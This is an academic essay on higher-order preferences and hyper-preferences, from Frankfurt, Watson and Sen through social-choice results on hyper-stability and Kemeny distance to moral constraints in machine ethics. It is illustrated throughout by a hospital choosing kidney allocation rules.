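3. Whoever acts for her should follow her moral view.

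If all three premises are true, the hospital should use the first stakeholder's endorsed ranking, LWB, rather than her stated one, BLW. Frankfurt and Jeffrey mainly support premise 1, and Sen supports premise 2. Premise 3 needs a separate defence, because someone can have a moral view without wanting anyone else to act on it.

### Can people rank their own preferences?

In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) observes that people put considerable effort into working out what they are really like and whether they can do anything about it. He thinks humans are probably the only animals that worry about this, and the only ones that can take themselves seriously. This supports premise 1, although worrying about one's motives is easier than putting them in order.

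It is also puzzling how a rational person could rank her preferences in a way that conflicts with them. Suppose the first stakeholder has considered everything that matters to her and prefers rule B to rule L. If the hospital acts on BLW, she gets B, and if it acts on LWB, she gets L. Since she prefers B, she should want the hospital to act on BLW. By this reasoning, rational people always endorse the preferences they already have, and asking about higher-order preferences is pointless.

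The reasoning holds only if her stated ranking includes everything that matters to her, and Sen's criticism of the single ranking explains why her stated ranking often does not. It may reflect how she feels about people who drank heavily but omit what she believes a hospital owes them. She can then rationally want the hospital to act on a different ranking. If her stated ranking does include her moral beliefs, it is also the one she endorses, and the hospital can use it.

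A more practical problem is that few people have a complete ranking of their preferences. A patient person could order the six possible rankings of three rules, but six rules have 720. Watson calls it "something of a fiction" that most people have clear conceptions of a good life, and he expects that on some matters a person "simply does not know what to do or say". However, the hospital needs much less than a complete ranking. It can ask the first stakeholder to make one comparison, between following BLW and following LWB.

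### Why a higher order need not carry authority

Not every preference about preferences expresses a moral view. A landlord may wish he felt less pity for tenants who fall behind on rent, because pity costs him money. His higher-order preference is morally worse than the preference he wants to lose. Premise 2 therefore needs something like Sen's version, in which people rank their preferences on moral grounds.

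Watson objects that being higher-order gives a preference no authority. According to Frankfurt, a person torn between two desires identifies with the one her second-order volition favours. But a second-order volition is also a desire, so invoking it only adds another desire to the conflict. She may not care which of her second-order desires wins, in which case she is a wanton one level up. A third-order desire would not help unless she cared about it, and the same is true at every higher level.

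Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and replied that a person can end it without being arbitrary by identifying "decisively" with one of her first-order desires. Her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders, because she has decided that there is nothing further to ask.

Watson finds this reply lame. If a decisive commitment just means refusing to go up another level, it is arbitrary. If the commitment itself gives the desire its authority, the levels of desire are unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon writes that Frankfurt kept looking in many of his articles for what makes a desire truly a person's own, and that the answer "has proved to be an elusive one".

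Watson replaces the distinction between lower-order and higher-order desires with one between desiring and valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but see no value in doing so. His values are the principles and ends that he would say, in a calm and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. People who deliberate usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires should move them to act. Their answer then gives them a reason to want the corresponding desire to move them. This higher-order preference comes from what they value, and so does any authority it has.

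This is a good objection to Frankfurt, but a weaker one to premise 2. If the first stakeholder wants the hospital to act on LWB because she values treating patients equally, her higher-order preference is good evidence of her moral view, wherever its authority comes from.

The hospital still needs to ask her the higher-order question, although Watson's account suggests it could just ask which rule is morally best, because people may answer the two questions differently. In surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, respondents' moral approval of sacrificing passengers did not extend to having the law enforce it.

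People can also misreport their higher-order preferences. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, describes people who pretend to have a preference because it seems fashionable or sophisticated, and who may end up convincing themselves. People are probably more likely to do this when asked which ranking a hospital ought to act on than when choosing between two patients. Someone might endorse LWB because it sounds kind, yet be content for the hospital to use BLW. Harsanyi tests whether an addict really wants to quit by whether he will do something about it, such as seek medical help. A survey has no equally good test, though it could at least let people answer anonymously and tell them that the hospital will use their answers.

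### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Even a sincere moral view can be worse than the preference it condemns. The standard example is from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a boy from a slave-holding town, helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. He believes he is stealing from Jim's owner, and he resolves to give Jim up. When he meets men looking for runaway slaves, he cannot go through with it, and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he reproaches himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

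If someone acting for Huck had asked him which of his preferences to follow, he would have chosen his conscience, and Jim would have gone back to slavery. Huck's beliefs were also common. Harsanyi notes that most people who grew up in slave-holding societies claimed to have a clear moral intuition that their society's practices were justified.

One could defend premise 2 by denying that Huck's conscience expresses his values, but by Watson's own test it does seem to express them. Watson describes someone whose upbringing taught him always to avoid divorce, and who still recoils from it even though he sees no justification for staying married. He may call divorce wicked and feel guilty about wanting one, but this attitude comes only from his upbringing and is not one of his values. Huck, by contrast, has never come to doubt what his town taught him. Asked in a cool moment, he would say that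 stealing is wrong and that Jim belongs to his owner.

The case is a bigger problem for premise 2 if Huck's sympathy for Jim is a moral response that his upbringing has left him unable to recognise as one. He notices that Jim trusts him and longs to be free, and these are good moral reasons to help. The preference he is ashamed of would then reflect more moral understanding than the one he endorses.

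A defender can reply that a person's "moral view" is the view she accepts, whether or not it is good. That saves premise 2 but makes premise 3 harder to believe, since it is unclear why anyone should follow Huck's moral view when it means returning Jim to slavery.

Hare, in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, explains how a conscience can go wrong in this way. Everyday moral thinking relies on general principles that people absorb as they grow up and cannot break without great repugnance. Hare thinks people need such principles because they are usually too ignorant, hurried or self-interested to work out the right action each time. But those who teach the principles are fallible, so people also need a slower kind of thinking to check the principles against actual and hypothetical cases. A hospital could encourage this by giving stakeholders difficult cases before asking what they endorse,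 though this would not guarantee that they would give up a bad principle.

Combining many people's endorsed rankings would not have helped Jim either, because most of the free adults in Huck's town would have endorsed slavery. Counting Jim among the stakeholders would have mattered more than choosing correctly between Huck's two preferences.

### When oppression shapes what people endorse

Oppression can also affect the moral views of the people it harms. Imagine a woman who has heard all her life that her brothers' health matters more than hers. She tells a hospital that she would prefer to be treated first, because she wants to live, but that it should act on a ranking that puts her brothers first, because she believes a good sister would. If the hospital follows the ranking she endorses, it does what her upbringing taught her to want and sets aside her wish to live, which her upbringing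 did not remove.

One could reply that the hospital should count only what she would still endorse after thinking about how she came to believe it. This could work if she also holds some value that conflicts with what she learned about her brothers, for example that everyone who is equally ill has an equal claim to treatment. But as Watson points out, people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of others that they keep. If her upbringing has shaped all the values that bear on the question, reflection may not change her view.

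A designer can just as well make the opposite mistake, by deciding that oppression has distorted the woman's answer and replacing it with one he considers healthier. This deprives her of a say for a second time, and she may have thought about her family more carefully than he has. It seems better to use such doubts to decide how to ask, for example by speaking to her without her brothers present and giving her time, than to decide whose answers to keep.

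### Is it paternalistic to follow someone's moral view?

Suppose the hospital has correctly identified a person's moral view, and the view is decent. Premise 3 still allows whoever acts for her to deny her something she asks for if she herself thinks it is wrong. This looks like paternalism, which is interfering with people for their own good.

Harsanyi's answer relies on what he calls preference autonomy. In deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". An addict who concludes after careful thought that he should quit, and who seriously tries to, really does prefer to quit, even if he keeps giving in. If he concludes after equally careful thought that he is better off with the drug, his real preference is to keep using it.

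Harsanyi applies the same test to dying patients who risk becoming addicted to their painkillers. He expects most to want the drugs, but mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly. Harsanyi would let each patient decide, whereas a paternalist with a fixed idea of what was good for patients would treat them all alike.

This answer works best when people have said what they want. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to act for people's "real" selves can use that claim to ignore what those people say. A machine that guessed a person's endorsed ranking from her behaviour, and then overrode her requests, would raise the same worry. The worry is much smaller if she chose the ranking herself and can change it whenever she likes, though this freedom is a drawback for the addict, who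 may change his ranking every time he feels the craving.

The charge of paternalism is also weaker when a decision mainly affects other people. If the hospital ignores the first stakeholder's stated preference for B, it does not interfere with how she lives. It only declines to penalise other patients on her behalf, and she did not want them penalised anyway.

Harsanyi himself thought society should disregard some of what people endorse. He excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility, even when people held these attitudes with full information. If the second stakeholder endorses B out of resentment towards people who drank, Harsanyi would exclude that preference, however firmly she endorses it.

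Another problem with premise 3 is that people do not always want others to enforce their moral views on them. Watson describes a man who decides that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him, although he still sees some value in sex. He might not want a dating service to turn him away if he ever tries to join, because he may think that living up to his decision is his own business. A better version of premise 3 would therefore require anyone acting for a person to follow the ranking that person wants acted on, given her moral view. Many people would probably choose to get what they ask for in decisions about their own lives.

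With these changes, the argument gives a designer a good reason to use the rankings people endorse when those people have reported them sincerely and can revise them. Huck's case shows that the result may still be morally wrong.

### Armstrong's proposal to let people set the weight of morality

So far the choice has been between following someone's moral view and following her stated preference. In *“Moral” as a preference label*, Stuart Armstrong, who was looking for a way to combine all of a person's preferences into one set, suggested something more gradual. People had asked whether his method would rank a taste for Abba or Beethoven as highly as a commitment to human rights. He replied that it would not, but that programmers should not build in the difference by hand.

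In Armstrong's view, "moral" is a label that people attach to some of their preferences. Most people want these preferences to have some priority over merely selfish ones, but they differ on how much. He treats this desire as a meta-preference, not a belief about what is important, and he wants each person's own meta-preferences to determine how much weight their moral preferences get.

Suppose the first stakeholder's feelings about blamed patients favour B over L with strength 3, and a preference she labels moral favours L over B with strength 2. B wins by 3 to 2 if she wants moral preferences to have no extra weight, but L wins by 4 to 3 if she wants them to count double. L wins whenever the weight is above 1.5.

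Weights can also represent a difference that an all-or-nothing choice cannot. Watson contrasts a celibate man with one who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. The celibate man regards giving up sex as a loss worth accepting, while the other sees no loss. Both endorse abstinence, but only the celibate man would want his desire to have some weight.

Under Armstrong's proposal, the designer doesn't have to decide how much morality should matter. Morality gets only as much weight as each person wants, which also makes paternalism less of a concern. The drawback is that this applies even to people who care little about morality. If a resentful person wants her moral preferences to count for nothing, the system acts fully on her resentment.

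Watson's objection applies to this proposal too, since a meta-preference is one more preference and needs some authority to set the weights of the others. Armstrong could answer that something has to set the weights, and that the person's own view is a better basis than the programmer's. That is a reasonable way to choose whose weights to use, but it does not show that those weights are good.

The label "moral" is vague. Armstrong notes that many people have almost moral preferences about culture and entertainment. He wants the combined result to change little if a borderline preference, such as "everyone should know their own history", gains or loses the label. This is hard to achieve when the hospital must choose one rule, because relabelling may leave most decisions unchanged but can reverse close ones. If the first stakeholder gives moral preferences double weight, L wins by 4 to 3. If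 the system then reclassifies her preference for L as non-moral, B wins by 3 to 2.

A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that many moral preferences are about how to combine different people's values. Support for freedom of speech, for example, is partly a view about what should happen when people disagree over what anyone may say. The first stakeholder might similarly believe that nobody's wish to penalise patients, including the second stakeholder's, should affect who gets a kidney. She cannot express that belief by changing the weights within her own ranking.

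## Hyper-preferences as rankings of rankings

Armstrong's weights determine how much each preference counts towards a person's final ranking, but not how she compares that ranking with the others she could have had. That comparison is her hyper-preference, which lists every possible ranking of the alternatives from most to least wanted. Economists who study voting developed the formal theory, mostly with contests and committees in mind rather than morality.

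### When the outcome is itself a ranking

Most elections pick a winner, so voters only need opinions about the candidates. Some collective decisions produce a ranking instead. Lainé, Ozkes and Sanver (2015), in *Hyper-stable social welfare functions*, mention song contests and the assignment of people to tasks. The kidney program would be another case if the hospital wanted its three rules ranked, so that it had a fallback when it could not use its first choice. In theory, each voter should then rank the possible rankings.

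There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways to rank n alternatives without ties. A hyper-preference is a ranking of all n! of these rankings, also without ties. The three kidney rules have 3! = 6 rankings, so there are 6! = 720 possible hyper-preferences.

Few voters would fill in such a ballot. Theorists therefore ask each voter for one ranking of the alternatives and compute an induced hyper-preference from it, using a function that Lainé and colleagues call a preference extension. They could instead elicit the hyper-preference separately, by asking the voter to compare rankings.

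The economist Ken Binmore had a version of this idea in 1975. He argued that a rational person who ranks some alternatives is committed to a partial ranking of the rankings themselves. In 1992 the economists Bossert and Storcken used a more definite version, based on the Kemeny distance, which is the number of pairs of alternatives that two rankings order differently. They assumed that each voter prefers collective rankings that are closer to her own. They were studying whether voters can gain by lying, which depends on which collective rankings each voter prefers.

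### Betweenness and Kemeny distance

The first stakeholder in the kidney example states the ranking BLW: blamed patients last, then life years, then waiting time. It orders three pairs, and the other five rankings each agree with it on some of them or on none:

| Ranking | Pairs on which it agrees with BLW | Kemeny distance from BLW |
|---|---|---|
| BLW | B over L, B over W, L over W | 0 |
| BWL | B over L, B over W | 1 |
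| LBW | B over W, L over W | 1 |
| LWB | L over W | 2 |
| WBL | B over L | 2 |
| WLB | None | 3 |

The weakest condition that Lainé and colleagues consider is betweenness. Let P be a person's own ranking, and let Q and Q′ be two other rankings. If Q agrees with P on every pair where Q′ does, and on at least one more, then the person must rank Q above Q′. For the first stakeholder, betweenness requires BWL to be above WBL, and LBW to be above LWB.

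The name makes sense if one imagines changing BLW into its opposite, WLB, by repeatedly swapping two neighbours. There are two shortest routes:

- BLW → BWL → WBL → WLB
- BLW → LBW → LWB → WLB

BWL lies between BLW and WBL, so it departs less than WBL does from BLW, the ranking she gave. Betweenness can compare two rankings only if they lie on the same route from hers. It can't order BWL and LWB, because BWL keeps B on top while LWB keeps L over W, so neither agrees with her ranking everywhere the other does.

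Kemeny distance can compare rankings on different routes because it counts the swaps of adjacent options that separate each one from her ranking, BLW. BWL is one swap away and LWB is two, so BWL is placed above LWB. Of the 720 possible hyper-preferences, six respect betweenness, and four of those also respect Kemeny distance. These four differ only in how they order the rankings that are equally far from BLW, which are BWL and LBW at one swap, and LWB and WBL at two.

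Counting swaps treats every pair as equally important, which Lainé and colleagues point out is often wrong. Someone who thinks that a, b and c deserve gold, silver and bronze may mind a mistake about gold more than one about bronze. But if the outcome assigns people to equally important tasks, there is no reason to treat one mismatch as worse than another. The kidney case is more like the medals, because if the hospital mostly uses its top rule, LBW replaces the rule that the first stakeholder asked for, while BWL only changes the fallback.

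*Hyper-stable collective rankings* (Lainé, 2015) describes the lexicographic extension, which suits such cases. It compares rankings by their top places first and goes further down only if those are the same. For someone who states BLW, it gives the order BLW, BWL, LBW, LWB, WBL, WLB. The inverse lexicographic extension starts from the bottom place and gives BLW, LBW, BWL, WBL, LWB, WLB, which would suit someone who cares most about which rule comes last.

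Both of these orders respect Kemeny distance when there are three alternatives, but they need not when there are four. If a person's ranking is abcd, the lexicographic extension puts adcb above bacd because a keeps its first place, although adcb is three swaps away and bacd only one. A person who states abcd could sincerely prefer either adcb or bacd, so a designer who uses one formula for everybody is guessing which they prefer.

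### Testing a voting rule against itself

Replacing a full hyper-preference with a single ranking loses information, and one might worry that the fuller ballots would have produced a different result. Lainé and colleagues turn this worry into a test, which they call hyper-stability:

1. Each person reports one ranking of the alternatives, and the aggregation rule combines these into a collective ranking. If it leaves ties, write down every way of breaking them.
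2. Turn each person's ranking into a hyper-preference that respects betweenness.
3. Treat all the possible rankings as candidates, and apply the same aggregation rule to the hyper-preferences.
4. Check whether some collective ranking from step 1 comes first, perhaps jointly with others.

A rule is hyper-stable if it passes for every profile and every allowed way of doing step 2. The rule has to be neutral, meaning that the names of the alternatives make no difference, because otherwise we couldn't apply the same rule to rankings in step 3. Lainé and colleagues also define a weaker property, Kemeny-stability, in which step 2 uses only hyper-preferences that respect Kemeny distance.

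The Borda count fails even this weaker test. Lainé and colleagues' counterexample has six people. With the kidney rules in place of their letters, three of them rank LWB, one ranks BWL and two rank BLW. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, L gets 8, B gets 6 and W gets 4, so the collective ranking is LBW. Their hyper-preferences, with five points for the top ranking down to none for the bottom one, can give these scores:

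| Ranking | From the three with LWB | From the one with BWL | From the two with BLW | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWB | 15 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| BLW | 3 | 4 | 10 | 17 |
| LBW | 9 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| WLB | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| BWL | 0 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| WBL | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |

The same people using the same rule now choose LWB, and the original winner comes third.

The failure depends on how people order rankings that are equally far from their own. The three people who rank LWB all put WLB above LBW, although both are one swap from LWB. If everyone instead split the points evenly between equally distant rankings, LBW would win by 19 to 18. This makes the result less alarming for a designer, since it shows that people could break ties in a way that causes the failure, but not that they usually do.

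### Which rules pass

For three alternatives, exactly one way of awarding points is Kemeny-stable, apart from multiplying all the scores by a constant. It gives 2, 1 and 0 points to the alternatives and 4, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 0 to the six rankings. Rankings equally distant from a person's own get equal points, so the order in which that person places them doesn't affect the scores. But Lainé and colleagues also prove that once the number of alternatives can vary, no scoring rule is Kemeny-stable if it always puts x above y when everybody does. Under betweenness alone, no scoring rule is stable.

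Some rules based on majority contests fail too. The Copeland rule ranks each alternative by how many others it beats. The Slater rule selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest majority verdicts. The Kemeny rule selects the ranking with the smallest total distance from people's rankings, and it fails the test that uses this same measure of distance. In Lainé and colleagues' counterexample, two people rank bca, three rank cab and four rank abc. The Kemeny rule selects abc when applied to these rankings, but cab when applied to a suitable set of hyper-preferences.

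The transitive closure of the majority relation is one majority rule that passes. It ranks x at least as high as y if x beats y directly or through a chain of any length in which each alternative beats the next. Without a cycle, it gives the ordinary majority ranking. Alternatives that form a cycle are tied.

In his own paper, Lainé uses the word "hyper-stable" for a different property. There a rule passes if it works with one suitable extension, the same for everybody, and it does not have to survive all of them. On the other hand, every ranking that comes first in step 4 has to be compatible with the original result, not just one. The choice of test changes several verdicts:

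| Rule | Must work with every extension that respects betweenness | Must work with one suitable extension |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Fails | Open |
| Copeland | Fails | Fails |
| Slater | Fails | Passes |
| Kemeny | Fails | Passes |
| Transitive closure of majority | Passes | Passes |

The Slater and Kemeny rules pass Lainé's test with the lexicographic extension. This extension helps because each person's hyper-preference groups rankings by their first option (L, B or W) and orders the groups as that person orders the options. Choosing the best ranking then amounts to choosing the first option, then the second from those that remain, and so on. A rule that makes these choices consistently will reach the same ranking both ways.

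Binmore set a much stronger condition, requiring the whole collective ranking of rankings, not only its top, to fit the original result as far as his partial ordering could compare rankings. He showed that, for three alternatives, only three kinds of rule satisfy this condition: those that always copy a particular person's ranking, those that always reverse a particular person's ranking, and those that always declare everything tied. Hyper-stability avoids this impossibility because it applies only to the top of the collective ranking of rankings.

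### Why majority rule survives the test

The proof for pairwise majority uses swaps of adjacent alternatives in a ranking. In the kidney example, three of the five stakeholders prefer B to L. The rankings BLW and LBW differ only in the order of B and L, so anyone who prefers B to L agrees with BLW on every pair where she agrees with LBW, and on B over L as well. By betweenness, she therefore prefers BLW to LBW. The three stakeholders who prefer B to L are then a majority for BLW over LBW.

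The same argument works for any ranking. If a majority rejects the order of two adjacent items, swapping them gives a ranking that a majority prefers.

If any ranking beats all the others when the stakeholders vote on rankings, it has to be BLW, the result of the original vote. WLB, for example, can't beat all the others, because the majority prefers L to W and so also prefers LWB to WLB. The same argument rules out every other ranking except BLW, since each has at least one pair of neighbours that the majority prefers in the opposite order.

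There may be no such ranking, because majority preferences over rankings can also form cycles. The transitive closure then ties the rankings at the top, and BLW is still among them. For example, a majority supports each swap from WLB to LWB, then to LBW, then to BLW. A similar chain connects every other ranking to BLW, so none can rank strictly above it.

Lainé and colleagues state the swapping step more generally, allowing other alternatives between the two being swapped. Betweenness does not guarantee the step in that form. For example, a person who ranks WLB prefers L to B, but betweenness does not determine whether she puts LWB above BWL, because BWL has W above L, as she does, and LWB does not. The theorem still holds, since swaps of neighbours are enough to prove it.

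### Can people gain by misreporting?

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever get a result she likes better by reporting a false ranking. When the result is a collective ranking, she needs a hyper-preference to say which result she likes better. Bossert and Storcken used induced hyper-preferences, under which a person prefers collective rankings that are closer to her own.

The kidney example illustrates such a gain. On the stated rankings, the Borda count gave B 11 points, L 10 and W 9, so the collective ranking was BLW. The fifth stakeholder's own ranking is WLB, the exact opposite. If she reports LWB instead, B and L both get 11 points and W gets 8. If the hospital breaks ties in favour of L, the collective ranking becomes LBW, which is two swaps from her true ranking instead of three. She loses nothing by ranking W lower, because it comes last either way.

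According to Lainé and colleagues, Bossert and Storcken proved impossibility results about strategy-proofness under Kemeny distance. This suggests that a designer cannot prevent manipulation simply by choosing a better formula, although how much this matters in practice depends on how well people can predict each other's answers. The fifth stakeholder, for example, needed to know almost exactly how everyone else would vote. Lainé and colleagues also mention a study of the same question under betweenness, which they attribute to Bossert and Storcken and date to 2012. However, their bibliography lists only a 2014 paper by Bossert and Sprumont, *Strategy-proof preference aggregation*, which is probably the one they mean.

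This way of defining a gain misdescribes the first stakeholder. Suppose her feelings favour BLW, but she reports LWB because she wants the hospital to act on it. Her new report raises L to 11 points and W to 10 and lowers B to 9, so the hospital adopts LWB. She has reported the ranking she endorses, and the hospital has adopted it. But if gains are measured from BLW, her report counts as false and as having moved the outcome two swaps away from what she wants.

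### Why an induced hyper-preference cannot reject its own source

A person agrees with her own ranking on every pair, and with any other ranking on fewer pairs. Her own ranking therefore always comes first under betweenness. It also comes first under Kemeny distance, because its distance from itself is zero. Lainé explicitly requires this and calls the requirement regularity.

This is harmless for voting theorists, who assume that the ballot shows the outcome the voter most wants, but it makes an induced hyper-preference useless for recording moral conflict. If the hospital starts from the first stakeholder's stated ranking, BLW comes first. LWB, the ranking she endorses, can come no higher than third under betweenness and no higher than fourth under Kemeny distance. Her moral view cannot affect the result, because the calculation uses only the ranking she rejects.

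Sen's moral ranking of the households' preferences illustrates the problem. He put the other-regarding ranking first, the conditional ranking second and the self-interested ranking last. The conditional ranking is one swap from the self-interested ranking, and the other-regarding ranking is three swaps from it, so a hyper-preference induced from self-interest exactly reverses Sen's order. Betweenness alone implies this reversal.

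Lainé and colleagues connect their work to Sen. They suggest that if ordinary rankings express rationality and hyper-preferences express moral judgement, then hyper-stability is a kind of moral consistency, because the choice based on people's ordinary preferences does not conflict with the choice based on their morals. The suggestion works only for people whose moral judgement approves of their ordinary preference. Everyone in Lainé and colleagues' formal model meets this condition, because they calculate each person's moral judgements from that person's ordinary preferences.

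The kidney example shows how misleading the reassurance could be. If the hospital applies the lexicographic extension to all five stated rankings, BLW beats each of the other five possible rankings by three votes to two. The policy appears to have passed a moral check, but two of the three people who ranked B first believe B belongs last.

Now suppose the hospital gathers extra information only by asking the first stakeholder to rank the rankings, and she answers LWB, LBW, WLB, WBL, BLW, BWL. If the other four hyper-preferences stay as they were, LWB beats every other ranking by three votes to two.

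This answer is just what the lexicographic extension gives for someone whose ranking is LWB, so the hospital need only have asked which ranking she endorses and computed the rest. That would often be good enough, but the hospital would still have had to ask that question separately. It should also keep her stated ranking, because a hyper-preference with LWB on top reveals a conflict only when compared with a different stated ranking.

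A full hyper-preference can contain information that no extension would recover. Suppose a stakeholder thinks a hospital that penalises patients for their past should do so openly. She wants B last. If it can't be last, she would rather it came first than second, because in second place it might come into use without warning. Her hyper-preference, from best to worst, could be LWB, WLB, BLW, BWL, LBW, WBL. This violates betweenness, which requires LBW to come above BLW for anyone whose top ranking is LWB. Her view is unusual but coherent, and a formula that derived her hyper-preference from her top ranking would have misrepresented it.

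The full order also shows how strongly a person rejects her stated ranking. Someone who endorses LWB and puts her stated ranking, BLW, second would probably not mind much if the hospital followed it, but someone who puts BLW last would mind a lot.

### What it costs to ask

The number of rankings grows so fast that a full hyper-preference is practical only for very few alternatives. Each answer to a yes-or-no question can at best halve the remaining possibilities, and this gives a lower limit on the number of questions that any method needs in the worst case:

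| Alternatives | Possible rankings | Questions to find one ranking | Questions to find a full hyper-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | at least 10 |
| 4 | 24 | 5 | at least 80 |
| 5 | 120 | 7 | at least 661 |
| 6 | 720 | 10 | at least 5,802 |

A survey of ten questions about kidney rules is short, but eighty questions would exceed the sixty choices between patients that Keswani and colleagues included in one of their sessions. Comparing two whole rankings is also harder than comparing two patients.

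The obvious shortcut is to ask each stakeholder only for the ranking she places first. Lainé describes this as the usual approach in voting theory, although he says it entails a "dramatic loss of information". It takes no more work than collecting an ordinary ranking, but the designer has to ask the right question. Asking the first stakeholder which rule she prefers would produce BLW again. The hospital has to ask which order of the rules she wants it to act on, and it can do this one pair at a time, by asking whether it should put B above L, L above W, and so on.

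Once the designer has found the top ranking, he can fill in the rest with an extension and check it with a few more questions. For three alternatives, betweenness leaves six possible orders, and three questions are enough to pick one. If the designer also assumes Kemeny distance, two are enough. He should include some comparisons whose answers the formula already predicts, because these would reveal a stakeholder who doesn't fit the formula, such as the one who dislikes half-measures.

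In many cases the hospital will not need to know how people order the other five rankings. If it combines their endorsed rankings by pairwise majority, it does not use that order. The order matters when the hospital cannot do what a person most wants. The second stakeholder, for example, endorses BLW. Suppose legal advice and a shortage of data leave the hospital with only BWL and LWB to choose between. Betweenness does not determine which he would prefer, but the hospital could find out by asking him one question.

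### Ranking acts of choosing

Ji's *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (2025) presents another formal model, in which each person has an ideal preference that can differ from what she wants for herself. Induced hyper-preferences lack this separation. Ji's examples include an alcoholic who thinks he should prefer coffee to beer, and a parent who thinks her child should prefer homework to television.

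The things that people rank in Ji's model are acts of choosing. An act (x, A) consists of choosing x from a menu A, and Ji treats it as a display of preferring x to everything else on the menu. He derives this formula for its value:

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

Here v measures how good an option is according to the person's ideal preference, and r(A) is the option on the menu that she uses as a reference point.

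Suppose the first stakeholder is judging a hospital manager who can choose any of the three rules, and the stakeholder's ideal values are 3 for L, 2 for W and 0 for B. If she takes the best available option as her reference point, choosing L is worth 0 and choosing B is worth −3, so the manager can do something shameful but nothing to be proud of. Ji calls this attitude pure paternalism. If she takes the worst option as her reference point, choosing L is worth 3 and choosing B is worth 0. He calls this attitude pure libertarianism. She ranks the manager's three possible choices in the same order either way, but the two attitudes differ on whether it is good for the manager to have the choice.

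Ji also allows the reference point to vary with the menu, which leads to the odd prediction that adding a better option can leave a person less proud of his choice. For example, someone dividing money between himself and a stranger may be proud of choosing a fair split over a selfish one. If a third option is better for both of them than either split, he will take it, but he can no longer feel proud, because nobody deserves credit for an obvious choice.

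Under an important axiom in the model, any two menus each contain an option such that choosing one is exactly as good as choosing the other. It follows that "choosing" the only option on a menu is worth the same whatever that option is. A manager legally forced to use B does as well as one legally forced to use L. That is a sensible way to judge managers, but the patients at the back of the queue care about the rule, not what the manager's choice shows. Ji deliberately leaves preferences about outcomes out of his basic model and adds them in a later version, which is the one a hospital would need.

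One of Ji's methods for testing the model could help a designer who distrusts direct questions about preferences. In his experiment, a person chooses who will divide some money between them, after seeing what each candidate chose in earlier games with other people. By ranking the candidates, the person ranks the preferences their choices show. A hospital could similarly show stakeholders several managers' past decisions and ask which manager should run the queue. If the first stakeholder picks a manager who ignored blame, that is some evidence that she wants the hospital to act on LWB.

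The evidence would not show that her reasons were moral. The person in Ji's experiment cares only about how much money he gets, so he picks the candidate who looks most generous to people in his position. A stakeholder who expects to need a kidney could also pick a manager out of self-interest.

### The term and its neighbours in machine ethics

Machine ethics seems not to have adopted the word "hyper-preference", though it has several related ideas. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish three kinds of aggregation that a moral machine may need. Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of an option, uncertainty aggregation deals with not knowing the facts, and social aggregation combines the views of different people. A hyper-preference helps to settle which of a person's rankings should go into social aggregation, and is not itself a fourth kind.

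*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) comes closer, because it distinguishes the preferences that an alignment technique happens to elicit from a person's "all-things-considered" preferences, which include moral and social considerations. It also distinguishes both from her preferences about her own welfare, and warns that all three can differ. The first stakeholder's BLW would be an elicited preference, and her LWB could be an all-things-considered one. But an all-things-considered preference is still one ranking of the outcomes, so it corresponds to the top line of a hyper-preference and carries no information about the lines below.

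In *“Moral” as a preference label*, "meta-preferences" are more informal. They only set weights, so nobody has to compare complete rankings.

Even when hyper-preferences are rankings of rankings, the criterion varies. In voting theory, a person's hyper-preference ranks the possible collective rankings by how much they would like the group to end up with each one. Sen uses the idea to rank preferences by how moral they are. Lainé and colleagues add in a footnote that one could also read a hyper-preference as a ranking of other people, according to the preferences they hold.

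A designer who wants to combine people's answers must choose between the first two questions, because someone with democratic principles may answer them differently. The second stakeholder endorses BLW as his own contribution to the decision. He may also believe that the hospital ought to do whatever most stakeholders endorse, and know that this is LWB. In that case he will answer BLW when asked which ranking the hospital should count as his, and LWB when asked which ranking it should adopt. If the hospital asks only the second question and then takes a vote, his vote will repeat the majority's opinion and his own view will not be counted.

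## Moral principles as filters and priorities over preferences

Asking people to rank whole preference rankings takes many questions, and a hospital may be able to give each stakeholder only one short questionnaire. Some researchers in machine ethics therefore keep people's ordinary preferences and apply moral principles to them. A principle can rule out an option, determine whose preference gives way in a conflict, or change how much a preference counts.

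### Fusing preferences with principles

A group decision can satisfy most people's preferences and still break an ethical principle. To prevent this, *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) proposes replacing preference aggregation with "value/ethics/preference fusion". Fusion has to keep each agent's preferences consistent with that agent's own moral values and stop anyone's preferences from overriding ethical principles.

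The kidney example includes both cases. The first stakeholder states BLW but believes B should come last, so fusion would have to bring her preferences into line with her own values. The second endorses B, so his preferences already match his values, and only a principle he does not share could override his preferences.

Greene and colleagues want to represent principles as constraints. A hard constraint is either satisfied or violated. For example, "Never put patients last because others blame them" would remove B before anyone voted. A soft constraint can be satisfied to different degrees, and the system may override it when a bad action would do enough good overall. They would use hard constraints for basic ethical "laws" and prioritised constraints, which can depend on the context, for the rest of common-sense morality. A machine often can't be sure whether an action will break a law,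 so it would also have a limit on how likely a violation may be.

Soft constraints need a method for combining their scores, and the method can change the decision. *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017) describes two. Under fuzzy constraints, an option is only as good as its lowest score, while under weighted constraints, its costs are added up. Suppose one policy scores 0.5 out of 1 for equal treatment and 0.5 for years of life gained, and another scores 0.2 and 1. The first policy is better under fuzzy constraints because its lowest score is higher. If each cost is 1 minus the score, the second is better under weighted constraints, with a total cost of 0.8 against 1. Loreggia and colleagues think weighted constraints suit utilitarianism, and fuzzy ones suit the view that a moral violation in one respect spoils the whole option.

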